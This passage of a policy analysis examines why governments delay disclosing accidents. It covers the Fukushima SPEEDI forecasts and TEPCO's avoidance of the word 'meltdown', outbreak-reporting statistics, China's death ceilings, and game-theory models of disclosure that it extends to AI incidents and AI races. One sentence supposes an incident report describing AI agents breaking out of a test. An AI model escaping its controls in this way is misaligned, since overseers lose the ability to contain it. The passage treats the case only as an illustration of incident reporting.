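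Thousands of people from the town of Namie, just north of the plant, left on 12 March without guidance from Tokyo. Town officials expected the winter wind to carry the radioactivity south, so they led people to Tsushima, a district in the hills to the north-west. For three nights children played outside there and some families cooked rice in water from a stream. The plume was heading the same way, as the forecasts had shown, but the town's officials didn't learn this until two months later, according to The New York Times' *Japan Held Nuclear Data, Leaving Evacuees in Peril*.

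US forces received the radiation forecasts on 14 March, but the public did not receive them until 23 March. According to Stars and Stripes' *Japan told US military of radiation fallout days before public* (2012), Itaru Watanabe, the official who disclosed this, said the science ministry had wanted American support in the crisis. It was reasonable for US forces to have the forecasts early, because their crews were flying relief missions near the plant. But sharing the forecasts suggests that the ministry thought they were good enough to be useful.

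Much of the failure in the first days was confusion. Chino writes in *Verification! Predicted Information Provided from SPEEDI during the Fukushima Daiichi Nuclear Accident* that the system sent its predictions to the relevant agencies as the manual required, but the people deciding on evacuations did not take them into account. Mainichi (2012) reported that Fukushima's prefectural government received five days of forecasts and deleted them, almost all unread. Since officials had barely looked at the forecasts, they probably did not delete them to hide something.

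The withholding became deliberate on 15 March, when the science minister, Yoshiaki Takaki, and his senior officials agreed not to publish the forecasts, including one that assumed all the radioactive material in the cores would escape. According to an internal document quoted in The Japan Times' *Ministry hid data on fallout from public* (2012), this prediction "could by no means be released to the public". When Haruki Madarame, the chairman of the Nuclear Safety Commission, published a first estimate on 23 March, he said openly that he had hesitated because the announcement would cause "social turmoil", according to a Mainichi report reproduced in Marxists Internet Archive's *What Did They Know...?*.

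Goshi Hosono, a close adviser to the prime minister, defended the delay by saying that the forecasts were incomplete and inaccurate, and that he first saw them on 23 March and published them that day. The two main inquiries disagreed about how far this excuses the government. The parliamentary commission, NAIIC (2012), judged that without figures from the reactors the forecasts were not reliable enough to set evacuation zones. The *Final Report* of the government's own committee, ICANPS, held that even the crude maps could have helped towns choose when to leave and in which direction. Both findings can be right, because officials need to know the doses to decide whether to evacuate a town, but the people of Namie had already left and needed only to know which direction to avoid.

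Later in March, the United States measured the contamination on the ground from aircraft and passed the results to Japan, but the ministry and the nuclear regulator did not use them. The excuse that the data rested on guesses about the reactors did not apply here, because these were measurements. Yukio Edano, who had been the government's spokesman during the crisis, apologised in June 2012, according to *Japan officials failed to use US data on spread of Fukushima radiation* (2012).

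Most of the people from Namie were in Tsushima between 12 and 15 March, before or just as the ministry decided to keep the forecasts secret, so confusion probably did more than concealment to send them there. The decision of 15 March mattered more to people who lived to the north-west and stayed for weeks. United Nations scientists have since found no health effects they could attribute directly to radiation from the accident, but nobody could have been sure of that at the time.

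### The word "meltdown" and the worst case

On 12 March a spokesman for the regulator told reporters that the core of one reactor might be melting, and the agency soon replaced him. Its inspectors had found radioactive tellurium near the plant, a sign that fuel was badly damaged, but the regulator did not publish that finding until June. *Japanese federal agencies none too "SPEEDI" at admitting truth about meltdowns*, by the campaign group Beyond Nuclear, contrasts the readings with what officials told the press. The plant's owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), spoke only of "core damage" before acknowledging a meltdown in the first reactor in mid-May and in the other two on 24 May.

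For years TEPCO said it had no agreed definition of a meltdown. In February 2016 it admitted that its emergency manual defined one as damage to more than 5% of the fuel, and that instrument readings had passed this level within three days of the tsunami. That June, a panel of lawyers hired by the company reported that Masataka Shimizu, TEPCO's president in 2011, had ordered staff not to use the word "meltdown". During a press conference on 14 March 2011, an official had handed the vice-president a note with this instruction and whispered that it came from the prime minister's office.

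The panel thought Shimizu probably believed the prime minister's office wanted this, but it had not interviewed the politicians concerned. Edano and the former prime minister, Naoto Kan, denied giving any such instruction. Shimizu may have been guessing at what his superiors wanted, as the officials below Gorbachev often did. In TEPCO's defence, nobody could see inside the reactors, and "core damage" was true. But the company avoided the term ordinary people would have understood, and in 2016 its president accepted that this had been a cover-up.

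Fear of panic best explains the secrecy over the worst-case study. Kan asked Shunsuke Kondo, the head of Japan's Atomic Energy Commission, to work out how bad the accident could become. On 25 March Kondo described a chain of further explosions that would force workers to abandon the plant. People within 170 kilometres of it might then have to leave, and those up to 250 kilometres away, including people in Tokyo, might want to. Only a small group saw the study, and the public learned of it around the end of the year. Hosono later said that publishing it would have caused needless worry, because people would have had time to leave if the scenario had begun.

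That defence is stronger than the one for the SPEEDI forecasts, because Kondo was describing something that might happen, and some people could have died if millions had tried to leave Tokyo at once. Still, foreign embassies had to advise their citizens on whether to stay, and they lacked the Japanese government's own estimate of the danger. The Americans had their own fears, but Stars and Stripes' *Report Japan US tried to calm public even while fearing the worst* (2012) describes a US admiral who told a military audience that the accident was no direct threat to Yokosuka Naval Base, about 150 miles to the south, and told the newspaper that it "can't get big enough to drive us to an evacuation".

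### What parliaments, reporters, courts and voters changed

In both countries the facts about the accident came out much sooner than the facts about the withholding.

| What officials withheld | When they had it | When the public learned of it | How it came out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause of the Windscale fire | October 1957 | November 1957, in part | White Paper, after questions from MPs |
| Penney report and the reason for keeping it secret | October 1957 | January 1988 | Release of state papers after 30 years |
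| SPEEDI forecasts | From 11 March 2011 | 23 March to late April 2011 | Government release |
| Science ministry's decision to withhold forecasts | 15 March 2011 | March 2012 | Press report of an internal document |
| Worst-case study | 25 March 2011 | About the end of 2011 | Press reports |
| TEPCO president's instruction | 14 March 2011 | June 2016 | Company panel, after a prefecture's questions |

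Parliamentary pressure shortened the first delay at Windscale. MPs asked for the findings before Macmillan had read them, and within two weeks he gave them a partial account. By contrast, the Soviet Union took almost 32 years to acknowledge Kyshtym. But democratic pressure did little to open the Penney report itself, which stayed closed for 30 years.

Japan did better partly because its inquiry was more independent. Penney reported to the Authority that ran the reactor, and his committee's work belonged to the government. When an MP asked for an inquiry led by someone less involved, Macmillan replied that practically all the experts worked for the Authority. NAIIC was the Japanese parliament's first independent commission, and it reported to the heads of both chambers, so ministers could not recall copies of its report. In July 2012, 16 months after the accident, it concluded that the disaster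 was "clearly 'man-made'", as quoted in Common Dreams' *Fukushima Nuclear Disaster 'Clearly Man-Made', says Parliamentary Panel* (2012). Even so, NAIIC did not uncover Shimizu's instruction. That came out only after years of persistent questions from Niigata, a prefecture where TEPCO had another plant and the elected governor had a say in whether it could restart.

Courts contributed less, because prosecutions and lawsuits over Fukushima dealt mainly with whether TEPCO and the state should have prepared for a large tsunami. No one was punished in these cases for withholding a forecast. Japan's Supreme Court held in 2022 that the state was not liable for the damage, and in 2025 it upheld the acquittal of former TEPCO executives.

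Elections are a weak check on well-kept secrets. Macmillan had said openly that he would not publish the Penney report, but when he won comfortably in 1959, voters did not know that his main concern had been the Americans. Kan's party lost heavily in 2012, partly because of Fukushima, but voters also had several other complaints. An upcoming election can even encourage silence, because a minister who expects the documents to stay closed until after he retires gains more from hiding bad news than from announcing it.

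The two cases are better evidence that delays by democratic governments are eventually exposed than that these governments disclose accidents quickly. Japan's delays were shorter than Britain's, but Japan was also acting half a century later, in a civilian accident that foreign aircraft could measure, and two cases are too few to show which of these differences mattered. Both delays were eventually exposed in unusual detail. British archives revealed even the prime minister's notes in the margins, whereas Xi Jinping's instructions of 7 January 2020 remain unpublished. However, the information could have helped the families in Tsushima for only three days, and no inquiry, court or newspaper uncovered it in that time.

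## What predicts timely reporting across countries

Officials in each of the seven accidents described so far both missed things and held things back, so these cases don't show whether states generally report late because they can't detect events or because they prefer to keep quiet. Only infectious disease has enough recorded events to compare countries statistically. Even there, earlier studies focused largely on the ability to detect and report, according to the research plan *Investigating the barriers and enablers to outbreak reporting in the Asia-Pacific region*.

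### From the first patient to the first public word

The basic measurements come from Chan, Brewer and colleagues' 2010 study of outbreaks that WHO had listed between 1996 and 2009. *Global Capacity for Emerging Infectious Disease Detection, 1996–2014* (Kluberg, Mekaru and colleagues, 2016) extended it by five years, to 347 outbreaks with a known start. In these data, an outbreak starts when the first patient has symptoms or seeks care. Discovery is the earliest sign that someone had noticed the outbreak, such as a laboratory result or an alert. Public communication is the earliest public report from anyone, including WHO, a local official or doctor, and online services that collect outbreak news.

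Chan and colleagues found a median of 23 days from the start of an outbreak to its discovery and 32 days to public communication. Over the longer period, the medians were 20 and 32 days. Both delays shortened after the mid-1990s, but discovery improved faster. Each year, an undiscovered outbreak's likelihood of being discovered on any given day rose by about 5.5% relative to the year before, while the equivalent likelihood for public communication rose by 2.5%.

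After the International Health Regulations took effect in June 2007, the daily chance of discovery was 84% higher than before. The daily chance of public communication was 18% higher, a difference that could be due to luck. The regulations may not have caused the improvement in discovery either, because it looks even larger if the data are split at 2005, two years before the regulations took effect.

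The measure of public communication records when an outbreak became public, regardless of who disclosed it, and WHO reports were the first public word in only a third of cases. A government that says nothing therefore looks prompt if a journalist exposes the outbreak in the first week. COVID-19 became public 23 days after the first recorded patient fell ill, more than a week faster than the median. Chinese officials withheld information in January 2020 about the virus spreading between people, but this would not count as a delay because the outbreak was already public.

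### Unable or unwilling

Worsnop (2019), in *Concealing Disease*, used data on the timeliness of outbreak reporting from 1996 to 2014 to test whether countries report late because they are unable to report sooner or because they are unwilling. The analysis found evidence that unwillingness delays reports, not only inability. Worsnop still considers better surveillance critical, but argues that it may not be enough while reporting an outbreak harms the country that reports it.

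States have some reason to expect economic losses from reporting an outbreak. About a quarter of the world's governments imposed trade or travel barriers during the 2009 H1N1 influenza pandemic, and about a quarter did so during the 2014 Ebola epidemic, although WHO held that such barriers add little protection.

Researchers can't directly observe a government's willingness to report, so they have to use a visible trait that ought to make silence more attractive, such as heavy dependence on trade or tourism. But countries that depend on tourism also differ from their neighbours in other ways that affect how quickly anyone notices a disease, including their airports and private clinics. A link between such a trait and late reporting shows that delays are longer where governments have more to gain from silence, but not that officials chose it. Measures of capacity have a similar weakness, because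 researchers can tell little from a national health budget about whether a clinic near the border has the right test.

Kluberg and colleagues offer a rougher way to separate the two. They grouped outbreaks by the country's polity score, which runs from −10 for a hereditary monarchy to 10 for a full democracy, and saw no noteworthy trend in either delay. They looked at each delay separately, though. Subtracting one median from the other, as in the last column here, gives a more suggestive picture:

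| Polity score | Median days to discovery | Median days to public communication | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 to 10 (most democratic) | 17 | 23 | 6 |
| 1 to 7 | 23.5 | 32 | 8.5 |
| −2 to 0 | 35 | 47 | 12 |
| −10 to −3 (most autocratic) | 10 | 32.5 | 22.5 |

The most autocratic countries discovered outbreaks fastest, but their publics then waited longest to hear about them. This is roughly what one would expect if these countries were able to report promptly but unwilling to do so.

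This is still weak evidence. The difference between two medians is not the typical interval for a single outbreak, each row is based on fewer than 90 outbreaks, and the 10-day figure could plausibly be anywhere from 4 to 22 days. The comparison also doesn't adjust for region or disease.

Inability, as well as unwillingness, can lengthen the time between discovery and publication. Saudi Arabia announced the first case of Middle East respiratory syndrome (MERS) about three months after the patient sought care, and Kluberg and colleagues attribute the delay to the lack of a definitive laboratory diagnosis. In Guinea in 2014, doctors did not at first recognise Ebola, and several months passed before the government announced the outbreak. Both countries would show a long gap between discovery and publication, and difficulty identifying the disease explains much of it.

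Development seems to matter more for discovery. Countries that had climbed furthest in the UN human development ranking since 1990 discovered outbreaks in a median of 5 days, compared with 26 days for those that had fallen furthest.

### A free press and the internet

In *Internet and Free Press Are Associated with Reduced Lags in Global Outbreak Reporting*, McAlarnen, Smith and colleagues (2014) used 318 of the outbreaks that Chan's team had collected to study which features of a country went with a shorter wait before an outbreak became public. Their model assumes that an unreported outbreak has the same chance *p* of becoming public each day. The probability that it stays unreported for exactly *y* days is then *p*(1 − *p*)^*y*, and the expected wait is (1 − *p*)/*p* days, which is 1 day if *p* is 1/2 and 30 days if *p* is 1/31. The model lets *p* vary between outbreaks with press freedom,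 internet use, health spending, mobile phone subscriptions and whether the disease comes from animals.

Press freedom and internet use were most strongly linked to faster reporting. The expected delay was more than a month in a country with no internet users and one day in a country where 75% of people were online.

But internet use grew almost everywhere in those years, while reporting was getting faster for several reasons, and the model does not control for time trends. The services that supplied many of the dates also searched the internet for news, so they would have found outbreaks sooner in countries with more news online. The effect of the internet is therefore probably smaller than the estimate.

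Health spending, the obvious measure of capacity, was weakly linked to longer waits. McAlarnen and colleagues attribute this largely to outbreaks in rich countries, such as legionnaires' disease in Norway and West Nile virus in the United States. Spending is probably a poor measure of how quickly a country can recognise a particular disease, rather than a cause of slower reporting.

Of the model's assumptions, the fixed daily chance of an outbreak becoming public fits concealment worst. Officials who have hidden an outbreak for ten weeks have a strong reason to continue, but the model treats it as no harder to bring into the open than one in its first week. For China in 2003, the model gives an expected wait of 13.3 days, which implies that fewer than one outbreak in 400 should stay out of public view for 12 weeks, as SARS did. The estimate fell to 5.7 days by 2009, and McAlarnen and colleagues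 suggest that scrutiny after SARS may have helped. But the model calculates these estimates from national statistics such as internet use, so the fall is not direct evidence that officials had become more candid.

Press freedom is also an imperfect guide to what a government wants, because where reporters can publish freely, news of an outbreak gets out even if the health ministry would have preferred to wait. A narrower comparison, *Is the reporting timeliness gap for avian flu and H1N1 outbreaks...?*, measured how far WHO's reports lagged behind unofficial ones and found a significant association with civil liberties. It could not account for communications infrastructure, so it may overstate the effect of openness. Laxminarayan and colleagues avoid some of these problems by following one disease, meningitis, in 54 African countries as the rewards for reporting changed.

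### Whether autocracies published worse COVID-19 figures

A government can report an outbreak on time and still falsify the numbers. During the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers looked for signs of this using Benford's law, which describes how often each digit comes first in many sets of numbers. The law predicts that a share log₁₀(1 + 1/*d*) of the numbers will begin with the digit *d*, or 30.1% for 1 and 4.6% for 9.

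Case counts in growing epidemics tend to follow Benford's law. If cases rise by a steady percentage each day, the total has to double to get from 1,000 to 2,000 but grow by only a ninth to get from 9,000 to 10,000, so it spends much longer on figures that start with 1 than on figures that start with 9. People who invent numbers usually spread the first digits too evenly.

Tests of COVID-19 data against Benford's law have produced conflicting results. Koch and Okamura's *Benford's Law and COVID-19 Reporting* (2020) found that China's confirmed infections matched the expected pattern and resembled those of Italy and the United States. Balashov, Yan and Zhu (2021) compared 185 countries and found that democracies and countries with higher incomes and more health spending were less likely to report data that deviated from the law.

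Neither result is much evidence for or against concealment. If a ministry halves every figure before publishing it, the halved figures fit Benford's law as well as the true ones. The test also cannot detect missing patients, such as those excluded by the narrow case definition in Wuhan. China's figures could therefore pass even if they left out most of the early cases.

Honestly reported figures can also fail the first-digit check. When a lockdown works, the total stops growing and may stay between 80,000 and 90,000 for weeks, so nearly every entry begins with 8. A country with few tests and irregular reporting can fail without intending to deceive, which may partly explain why poorer countries did worse.

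Comparing official COVID-19 deaths with the rise in deaths from all causes is a better check because it picks up omissions. But where many deaths go unregistered, the comparison is unreliable, and an undercount may again reflect weak administration rather than a lie.

### China's death ceilings

The clearest statistical sign of manipulation comes from accidental deaths in China. In 2004, China began a programme to reduce these deaths by giving each province a set of "death ceilings". Officials who exceeded them damaged their chances of promotion. *The Distortionary Effects of Incentives in Government* (Fisman and Wang, 2017) compared the deaths that provinces reported with their ceilings.

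Suppose a province's ceiling for one type of accident is 100 deaths. Officials can make roads and factories safer, but they can't control accidents finely enough to finish a year on 99 deaths rather than 101. If they report honestly, totals just above the ceiling should be about as common across many provinces and years as totals just below it. Fisman and Wang found a sharp break at the ceiling in every category of accidental death, which they think suggests manipulation.

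Some of the bunching could be genuine, since a province close to its limit in December might shut its most dangerous workplaces until January. But such efforts seem unlikely to produce so abrupt a break in every category, and an official could also stay under the limit by recording a death under another heading or in the following year.

The programme may also have saved lives. Reported accidental deaths fell further in provinces that also gave municipal officials safety incentives, which Fisman and Wang take as a sign that incentives at different levels of government reinforce each other. But municipal officials with more to lose also had more reason to adjust their figures, so reported deaths can't fully establish whether the programme saved lives.

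The ceilings penalized officials based on a number that their own administrations supplied. Officials could avoid the penalty by improving safety or by falsifying the number, and near the limit falsifying it was much easier. A regulator that ranked AI companies by how many incidents they reported would also tempt them to falsify their numbers.

### The events missing from the data

An outbreak that a government successfully hides never enters any of these datasets, and such omissions can reverse a comparison between countries. For example, two countries might each have 20 outbreaks. One reports all of them after about 30 days. The other permanently hides the worst ten and reports the mild ones after 20 days. The second country would look faster and more open in the data.

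The end date of a dataset can also make delays seem to shrink over time. Kluberg and colleagues found that extreme delays in discovery, those above 102 days, fell from an average of 2.5 a year to none after 2007. Some of that decline is surely real. But their data end in 2014, so they could include an outbreak that began in 1998 and stayed hidden for two years, but not one that began in 2013.

If closed countries conceal outbreaks more successfully, the missing cases will tend to make those countries look better than they are, and the link between secrecy and delay is probably stronger than the published one. This is an inference about outbreaks nobody has seen, and they may be missing for another reason. Countries with poor surveillance also miss outbreaks that nobody is hiding, and the two kinds of missing outbreak can't be distinguished in the data. Chan's team could use only 281 of the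 398 outbreaks they collected.

The data exclude laboratory accidents by design, so they would have left out an event like Sverdlovsk even if Moscow had reported it the same week. No one appears to have done a comparable study of how quickly states report nuclear or industrial accidents. Fisman and Wang's evidence covers the number of deaths in a single country, not reporting times. Serious nuclear accidents are too rare for this sort of analysis, and some stay secret for decades. In 1988, a dataset based on official Soviet announcements would still have omitted the 1957 accident at Mayak.

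## Models of when a state discloses an accident

Well-hidden accidents don't appear in statistics, but game theorists can still study the decision to hide them. They write down what a government would gain and lose from each choice, then work out when it would benefit from staying silent. Their models can't prove why a particular government kept quiet, and the numbers in the examples here are invented. But the models show what would have to change before a self-interested government would report an accident.

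### Why silence can give a secret away

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately published a result about sellers who know more about their goods than buyers do. Suppose buyers know that a seller has evidence of quality, which the seller can show for free but cannot forge. If the seller won't show it, buyers assume the worst. Almost every seller therefore shows it, which economists call unravelling.

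A government may disclose an accident because its neighbours would assume worse if it stayed silent. Suppose everyone knows that the government's inspectors have measured the harm the accident will do to the neighbours. The neighbours think 2, 6 and 10 are equally likely, and they impose sanctions equal to the harm they expect. If the government never published such findings, they would assume the average, 6. A government that found 2 would therefore rather publish and face sanctions of 2. Once the neighbours realise this, they infer that a silent government found 6 or 10, and they raise the sanctions for silence to 8. A government that found 6 now also does better by publishing. A government that found 10 gains nothing by publishing, because the neighbours can infer the 10 from its silence.

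Unravelling can hurt the party that is forced to disclose. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of an AI system that can prove to an attacker whether a defender is strong or weak. The system reveals when the defender is strong, because this deters an attack, so the attacker takes silence as proof of weakness. On average, the defender ends up worse off than if the system had no information about its strength. A government might resist publishing its good safety inspections for the same reason, since the first missing one would attract attention.

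### Why accidents stay secret anyway

Unravelling fails if outsiders don't know whether a government has any evidence. Ronald Dye showed this in 1985 for company managers whose investors can't tell whether a silent manager has bad news or no news. In the example, suppose the neighbours know about the accident but think there is an even chance that nobody has measured the harm. Governments that found 2 or 6 still publish. But a government that found 10 now looks the same as one with no measurements if it stays silent, and its silence lowers the neighbours' best estimate of the harm from 10 to 7. Japan was in a similar position in March 2011, when people around the world knew about the accident at the Fukushima reactors but few outsiders knew that officials had fallout forecasts.

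Staying silent is even safer when nobody abroad knows about the accident. If neighbouring countries see only a 20% chance that one happened, they expect a harm of 1.2. Publishing would increase the sanctions against even the government with the mildest finding from 1.2 to 2, so no government publishes. The Soviet Union was in roughly this position after the explosion at Mayak.

Company filings suggest that outsiders may infer little from silence. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) matched 1,901 AI incidents to companies' filings with the US securities regulator. It classed 950 as missed, meaning the company had not disclosed that type of risk before the incident or in its next regular filing. If investors had treated every such omission as bad news, companies would have had a strong reason to disclose the risk.

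Disclosure can also do damage whatever the evidence shows. Robert Verrecchia showed in 1983 that managers in this position publish only news good enough to outweigh the damage. Suppose that everyone again knows the government has measured the harm, but publishing adds 3 to its loss because it reveals what the facility was for. A government that found 2 still publishes, because it loses 5 by publishing and 6 by staying silent. One that found 6 stays silent, because it would lose 9 by publishing and 8 by staying silent. If publishing adds 5 instead, nobody publishes. The added loss was exceptionally high at Sverdlovsk, where the leak came from a weapons programme.

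### Weighing sanctions against help

*Incentives for surveillance and reporting of infectious disease outbreaks* (Malani and Laxminarayan, 2007) describes a game between a country, its trading partners and WHO. The country decides how much to spend on surveillance and, if it detects an outbreak, whether to report it. A report brings medical help from WHO and sanctions from the trading partners. The outbreak then either fades or grows into an epidemic.

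The decision depends on four quantities:

- *S* is what the country loses from reporting sanctions;
- *c* is the amount of outside help that a report brings;
- *p*(0) and *p*(*c*) are the probabilities of an epidemic without and with that help;
- *y* is the harm an epidemic would do inside the country, in the same units as *S*.

A country that stays silent expects to lose *p*(0)*y*. A country that reports expects to lose *p*(*c*)*y* + *S*. It has already paid for surveillance either way, so that cost drops out. Reporting is at least as good as silence when

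*S* ≤ [*p*(0) − *p*(*c*)]*y*.

The country reports if sanctions would do it less harm than outside help would prevent. If an epidemic would do 10 units of harm and help cuts its probability from 0.5 to 0.2, help prevents 3 units of expected harm. The country therefore reports if sanctions would do 2 units of harm and stays silent if they would do 4.

Sanctions can be very large in practice. When Peru reported cholera in 1991, its neighbours banned its food, and it lost $790 million in food sales and tourism, far more than the epidemic cost it in health and productivity. If Peru had expected those figures, *S* would have exceeded *y*, and no amount of help would have made reporting worthwhile. Peru still reported, perhaps because it didn't foresee the bans, feared a much worse epidemic without help, or cared about something the condition leaves out.

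The condition for disclosure leaves out harm to other countries. If an epidemic would do four times as much harm abroad as at home, help worth 3 to the country itself is worth 15 to the world. A country facing sanctions of 4 for disclosing the epidemic would still not report it.

WHO and the trading partners can't easily encourage a country to report by promising extra help or lighter sanctions. Once a report has arrived, WHO gives the help that seems best at that point, and the partners impose the sanctions that best protect them. A country that understands this won't believe the promises unless some arrangement binds WHO and the partners to keep them.

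In the model, sanctions can also discourage a country from looking for outbreaks. With sanctions of 2 and outside help worth 3, the country gains 1 from each outbreak it detects and reports. With sanctions of 4, it would hide any outbreak it found, so it spends nothing on detection. This conclusion is too strong for most real countries, because Malani and Laxminarayan assume that the country cannot contain an outbreak without outside help. Most governments can do something for their own patients, so they have some reason to look.

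An earlier draft, by Laxminarayan and Malani (2006), allowed for governments that care little about their people or about the future. It also included later sanctions, imposed once an epidemic is too large to hide. Suppose a government gives its people's losses half their true weight. Help that was worth 3 is now worth only 1.5 to it, less than the sanctions of 2, so it stays silent. If it also expects later sanctions of 4 in an epidemic, help is worth 0.3 × (5 + 4), or 2.7, and it reports. But if it counts future losses at 70% of their value, help is worth only 1.89, and it stays silent. A leader who expects to leave office before the epidemic peaks might discount the future much more heavily.

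In these models the country decides once, but real officials can wait, and help becomes less valuable as they do. Resources' *The Right Combination of Carrots and Sticks* notes that plans for containing a severe influenza pandemic depend on someone recognising spread between people within about three weeks of the first case. Suppose help is worth 3 in the first week and 1 in the fourth, while the harm from sanctions is 2 throughout. A government that waits three weeks for certainty would then lose more than it gains by reporting, so it has a reason to conceal the accident even if it meant only to delay.

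### Sanctions on suspicion and better tests

Trading partners sometimes impose sanctions before a country has reported anything. In 2005 Vietnam banned poultry from 16 countries for fear of bird flu. US beef exports fell by 80% after the discovery of mad cow disease in 2003, although no person had caught it. Such measures often punish the innocent, but Malani and Laxminarayan found that they can encourage reporting.

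A country that already suffers from suspicion loses less by confirming it. If *T* is the cost of sanctions that a silent country bears, a report adds only *S* − *T*, and the condition becomes

*S* − *T* ≤ [*p*(0) − *p*(*c*)]*y*.

If a country would face sanctions of 4 for reporting an accident and receive help worth 3, it stays silent when nobody suspects it. If suspicion has already brought sanctions of 1.5, reporting adds only 2.5, which is less than the help is worth, so the country reports. This holds only if the sanctions for reporting replace those for suspicion. If partners add the two together, reporting still adds 4, and the country stays silent.

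Safe countries want to clear themselves of suspicion, but a negative test is easy to fake. Malani and Laxminarayan suggest that WHO could audit countries that ask for it. The safest would volunteer first, partners would become more suspicious of the rest, and the next safest would follow, until only the riskiest refused. An audited country could no longer hide an outbreak. The process can stall if one group of countries is much riskier than the group that volunteered before it.

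More surprisingly, a better test can discourage reporting. It gives fewer false alarms and misses fewer outbreaks, so partners have reason to react more strongly to a report (*S* rises) and to worry less about silence (*T* falls). Both changes make reporting less attractive relative to silence. But a better test also makes outside help more likely to go to a real outbreak.

Suppose 80% of a country's positive tests are correct. Help worth 3 in a real outbreak is then worth 2.4 on average. If partners impose sanctions of 3 for reporting and 1 for silence, reporting adds 2 in sanctions, less than the help is worth, so the country reports. A better test raises the share of correct positives to 95%, which makes the help worth 2.85. If partners respond with sanctions of 3.5 for reporting and 0.5 for silence, reporting adds 3, so the country hides a positive result and has no reason to pay for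 testing. If they respond less strongly, with 3.3 and 0.6, reporting adds 2.7 and the country still reports. Malani and Laxminarayan claim only that better tests may reduce reporting.

More accurate rumours are less likely to have this effect, because they also increase the sanctions on a country that says nothing during a real outbreak.

The claim about tests became more cautious between the draft and the published article. According to the introduction of the 2007 draft, better technology "actually reduces" countries' spending on surveillance. The formal result was weaker, because spending to avoid false alarms rises and spending to catch true cases is certain to fall only under extra technical assumptions. The proof also contains a note to check its transcription.

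*Incentives for Surveillance of Infectious Disease Outbreaks* (Malani and Laxminarayan, 2009) recast the decision as a signalling game, in which partners infer what a country knows from what it does. The published version, *Incentives for Reporting Infectious Disease Outbreaks* (Malani and Laxminarayan, 2011), keeps this approach and the finding about suspicion. Its abstract says only that better detection "may not promote" disclosure, because a truthful report then leads to a greater loss of trade, and it makes no claim about surveillance spending. The 2011 wording is safer to rely on. Some evidence supports the general approach, since Laxminarayan and colleagues found that countries' reports of meningitis changed with the incentives.

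### Adding a race and the risk of discovery

A government that reports an AI incident may also lose ground to a rival, and a government that hides one may be found out. The condition can take in both. Let *H* be the value of outside help, *R* the loss of race position, *d* the chance that outsiders discover a hidden incident, and *P* the penalty for the cover-up. Reporting costs *S* + *R* − *H* on balance, and silence costs *dP* on average. Reporting pays when

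*d* ≥ (*S* + *R* − *H*)/*P*.

This is illustrative arithmetic and comes from no published model. If help is worth 3, sanctions and the loss of race position cost 2 each, and the penalty is 4, reporting costs 1 on balance. Silence costs the same when *d* is 0.25, so reporting pays once the chance of discovery reaches one in four. Changing one value at a time moves the threshold a long way:

| Change from the starting values | Chance of discovery at which reporting pays |
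|---|---|
| None | 0.25 |
| No loss of race position | 0, so the government reports even if discovery is impossible |
| Loss of race position rises to 4 | 0.75 |
| No outside help | 1 |
| Penalty falls to 2 | 0.50 |
| Penalty rises to 8 | 0.125 |

A government that expects no help reports only if it is certain to be caught. If the loss of race position is above 5, it does not report at all.

The threshold also depends on how much a government loses if it is found out. If it suffers the sanctions and the loss of race position on top of the penalty, the expected loss from silence is 8*d*, and the threshold drops to 0.125. But the penalty may fall on people other than those who hid the accident. By the time Moscow admitted the explosion at Mayak, few of the officials who had hidden it were still in office.

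A heavy penalty can also keep a government silent once it has started to conceal an accident. Suppose it has been silent for a week and would face the full penalty of 4 for that week even if it now confessed. Confessing would leave it 5 worse off on balance, while being found out would leave it only 4 worse off, so it stays silent even if discovery is certain. Waiving the penalty for late confessions restores the threshold of 0.25, which is part of the case for leniency.

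An international body can raise *d* by publishing what it knows. *Empowered by Information* (Ge 2025) models a national leader, WHO and a group of powerful states, and assumes that WHO can also detect an outbreak. The powerful states send more help to a country they have close ties with, and impose fewer border bans on it, because disrupting its economy would hurt their own.

In one numerical example that fits Ge's formulas, a severe outbreak does 1 unit of harm to any country if nobody reports it. For an isolated country, reporting brings help that removes 0.6 of the harm and bans that add 0.8. The total rises to 1.2, so the country stays silent. A closely tied country reports, because help removes 0.9 and bans add 0.2, which lowers the total to 0.3. If WHO can publish without consent, the isolated country faces the bans either way, so it reports to avoid also looking dishonest.

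### What a rival learns from a report

How large *R* is depends on what the rival learns and does. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models two states racing to build a dangerous technology. Each state chooses how much to invest in safety, and investing more slows it down. The winner then uses the technology, and a disaster that harms both states is more likely if the winner invested less in safety.

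The danger depends heavily on how decisive the race is, meaning how much a small lead improves the chance of winning. Suppose two equally capable states both choose full safety, so each wins half the time. One considers reducing its safety from 1 to 0.8, which would create a 20% risk of disaster if it wins. Assume it places no value on losing. When the decisiveness parameter is 1, the cut raises its chance of winning only to 55%, and its chance of winning without disaster falls from 50% to 44%. When the parameter is 10, the cut raises its chance of winning to 88% and its chance of a safe win to 70%, so it cuts safety.

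Revealing capabilities can therefore help or harm, because states compete less when they learn they are far apart but may cut safety drastically when they learn they are close. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that the race is less risky with public information than with private information, except when it is very decisive.

Their model covers reports of capability, and a report of an AI incident can partly be one. An account of agents breaking out of a test reveals a failure of control, but it also shows the rival what the agents can do. Rivals often have reasons to publicise successes, such as signalling strength and driving competitors out of the race (*Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure*, 2016). Those reasons would not apply to a report that contained only the failure.

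Reporting an accident might also slow the rival state down. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, analyse two AI firms that can race or hold back, and suggest that the results may also apply to the United States and China. A disaster would end both firms' profits, and it becomes possible once the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research. Both firms race when the risk is low, but they can hold each other back without a government when it is high. At intermediate levels of risk, either outcome is possible.

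Suppose racing together raises both firms' profits by 10% a year, and keeping pace with safety research raises them by 5%. Both firms then do better at the slower pace if racing carries a risk equivalent to more than 5% a year, though each may still be tempted to run ahead. An honest account of an accident could convince both that the risk is above that level. The reporting state would then lose less ground than it feared, because its rival would slow down too. Fudenberg and Koh do not model this, since their firms already know how dangerous the technology is. The rival would also have to believe the report and not blame the accident on the reporting state's incompetence.

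Secrecy makes such restraint harder to sustain. Fudenberg and Koh find that if a firm's progress stays hidden until it releases a product, the firm can build a larger lead before its rival responds, which makes cheating more attractive. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) similarly concludes that a pause between two countries holds only while each still has time to respond to the other's secret advance.

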